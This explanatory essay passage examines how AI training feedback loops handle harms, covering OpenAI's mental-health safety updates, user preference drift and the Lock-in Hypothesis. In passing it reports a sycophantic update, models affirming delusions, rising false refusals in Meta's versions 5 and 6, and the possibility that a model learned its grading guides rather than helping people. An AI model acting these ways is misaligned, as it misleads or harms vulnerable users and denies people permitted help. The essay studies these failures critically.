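After OpenAI noticed the harms, it had to define and measure them before it could train against them. It also revised the Model Spec to state more explicitly that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming delusions and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Meanwhile, it released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI notes that its tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist at the time. When it later ran them, the August version scored 0.273 out of 1 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance.

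The October version of GPT-5 did much better. The clinician column in the table compares it with GPT-4o, and the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The automated scores are the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Area | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Automated score, August to October | Undesired replies in live traffic |
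|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | −39% | 27% to 92% | −65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −52% | 77% to 91% | −65% |
| Emotional reliance | −42% | 50% to 97% | about −80% |

The clinicians' ratings, which cover more than 1,800 replies, show a smaller improvement than the automated tests, in which failures in the first row fell by 89%. The automated scores may overstate the improvement because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned the guides better than it learned to help people. The clinicians could use their own judgement, but they weren't fully independent, because they came from a network whose members had also written ideal replies for OpenAI.

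Disagreement among the clinicians could also hide some of the improvement. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired replies then fell from 50% to 10%, the rated share would fall only from 50% to 22%, a reduction of 56% instead of 80%. But clinicians probably disagree partly because they have different views of good care, in which case there is no single true share.

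Outside criticism of the update was mild. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) described the figures as a sign of progress but also of the limits of algorithmic fixes, and noted that the experts disagreed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its definitions and methods improved. The update also slightly reduced factual accuracy.

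OpenAI was still working on the problem a year after the May admission. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually, as when a harmless-looking request follows earlier signs of despair. OpenAI trained the model to take more account of earlier messages, and added short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. In difficult tests within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant with the summaries improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell from these percentages how often the model still fails.

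### When users move towards the model

The model may itself be changing what users want, in which case a company can appear to catch up with them without having improved anything. The comparison of speeds so far has left this out by assuming that users change for their own reasons.

Suppose that a model writes answers of 100 words and users would prefer 200. Each round of training closes half of the gap, and users then close a fifth of the remaining gap by getting used to the longer answers. After one round, the model writes 150 words and users want 190. After two, the model writes 170 and users want 186, and the two eventually meet at about 183. Complaints about length disappear, and the company will credit its training with the whole improvement, although part of it came from users giving up a sixth of the extra length they originally wanted. This hardly matters for length, but it would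 matter more if users were getting used to flattery.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out a more worrying version for beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs and passes on a combined estimate. Each user treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes the user's own opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the user's increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. If $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ is the weight users give to the AI's, the group settles on a false belief whenever

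$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, this requires only that both weights exceed 0.1. If the weights stayed fixed as the group grew, the result would seem almost inevitable for a product with a billion users. But Qiu's team points out that people may pay less attention to a poll of millions than to a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out users who talk to one another or check facts.

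The team then looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat. If users were absorbing ideas from a model that had learned from users, the range of ideas in their messages should shrink, and shrink faster after the release of a version trained on newer human data. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of the three version changes the team could study. But over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

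Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, have led people to use the site for different tasks. WildChat's unusual users are another reason for doubt. The study also measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, not which replies they prefer. Roe and colleagues cite the study when they suggest that users' preferences may drift towards what models already do, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the study.

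People's preferences are less stable than training usually assumes, even without any influence from a model. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. About 400 participants completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices were repeated. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. If those departures were random, two answers by the same person to the same question would conflict between 11% and 32% of the time. A company that compared old and new labels could easily mistake such conflicts for a change in preferences.

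Some of the change seemed to be more than noise. Models trained to predict the least consistent participants became less accurate over time, and some people began basing their decisions on fewer facts about the patients. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether this reflects a considered view or just fatigue. Kidney allocation is also much more serious than a chatbot's tone, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

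How much weight old judgements should get depends on why preferences seem to have changed. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives judgements less weight as they age, and reports that it kept working on drifting preferences where standard DPO got worse. Reducing their weight makes sense if people have really changed their minds. If people are just inconsistent, it wastes useful data, because random errors cancel out best over many judgements. If the model has shaped what people now want, favouring recent judgements would speed up that change. Meta's old judgements seem to have remained useful, since the December reward model fitted all four batches at once.

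A company could check for this influence by showing the same replies to new and long-standing users. If the long-standing users liked the model's habits more, they might have grown used to them, or people who disliked those habits might have left. Keeping a random group of users on an older version for several months would better distinguish these two explanations, but those users would go without the newer model.

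### Whether the loop corrects itself

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting. False refusals rose in versions 5 and 6, and emoji use rose in versions 11 and 12, but both then fell. They conclude that temporary setbacks are "reliably resolved within a few iterations" when the team monitors the model closely. The refusal problem peaked before the public launch, so the team corrected it before it could affect most users. OpenAI's record also offers some support. It withdrew the flattering update within days, and it made the tests for emotional reliance and mental health part of its standard checks, so it should notice if a later model gets much worse on them.

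The opposing view is that the loop mostly addresses harm after it has happened. People in distress were using ChatGPT throughout the months when OpenAI had no test for how it responded to them, and the October update could not change conversations that had already ended. The new tests were also built from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so someone had to receive or provoke those replies first.

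Even Meta's successes depended on staff intervening, so "self-correcting" is too generous a term. When version 12 overused emojis, staff noticed, changed the annotation guidelines and rebalanced the data. Without those changes, further training would probably have kept producing too many emojis. Meta also corrected only faults it had chosen to measure, and its main published metrics don't include sycophancy or factual error.

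Each view fits the evidence for a different kind of fault. Rounds of a month or two are fast enough for gradual changes in language and topic if the team samples the right users and can recognise a bad reply. They are much less reliable when the people affected are few, satisfied or unlikely to complain, because the delay before anyone looks for the fault can be far longer than a round. Testing for a fault doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected either, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm.
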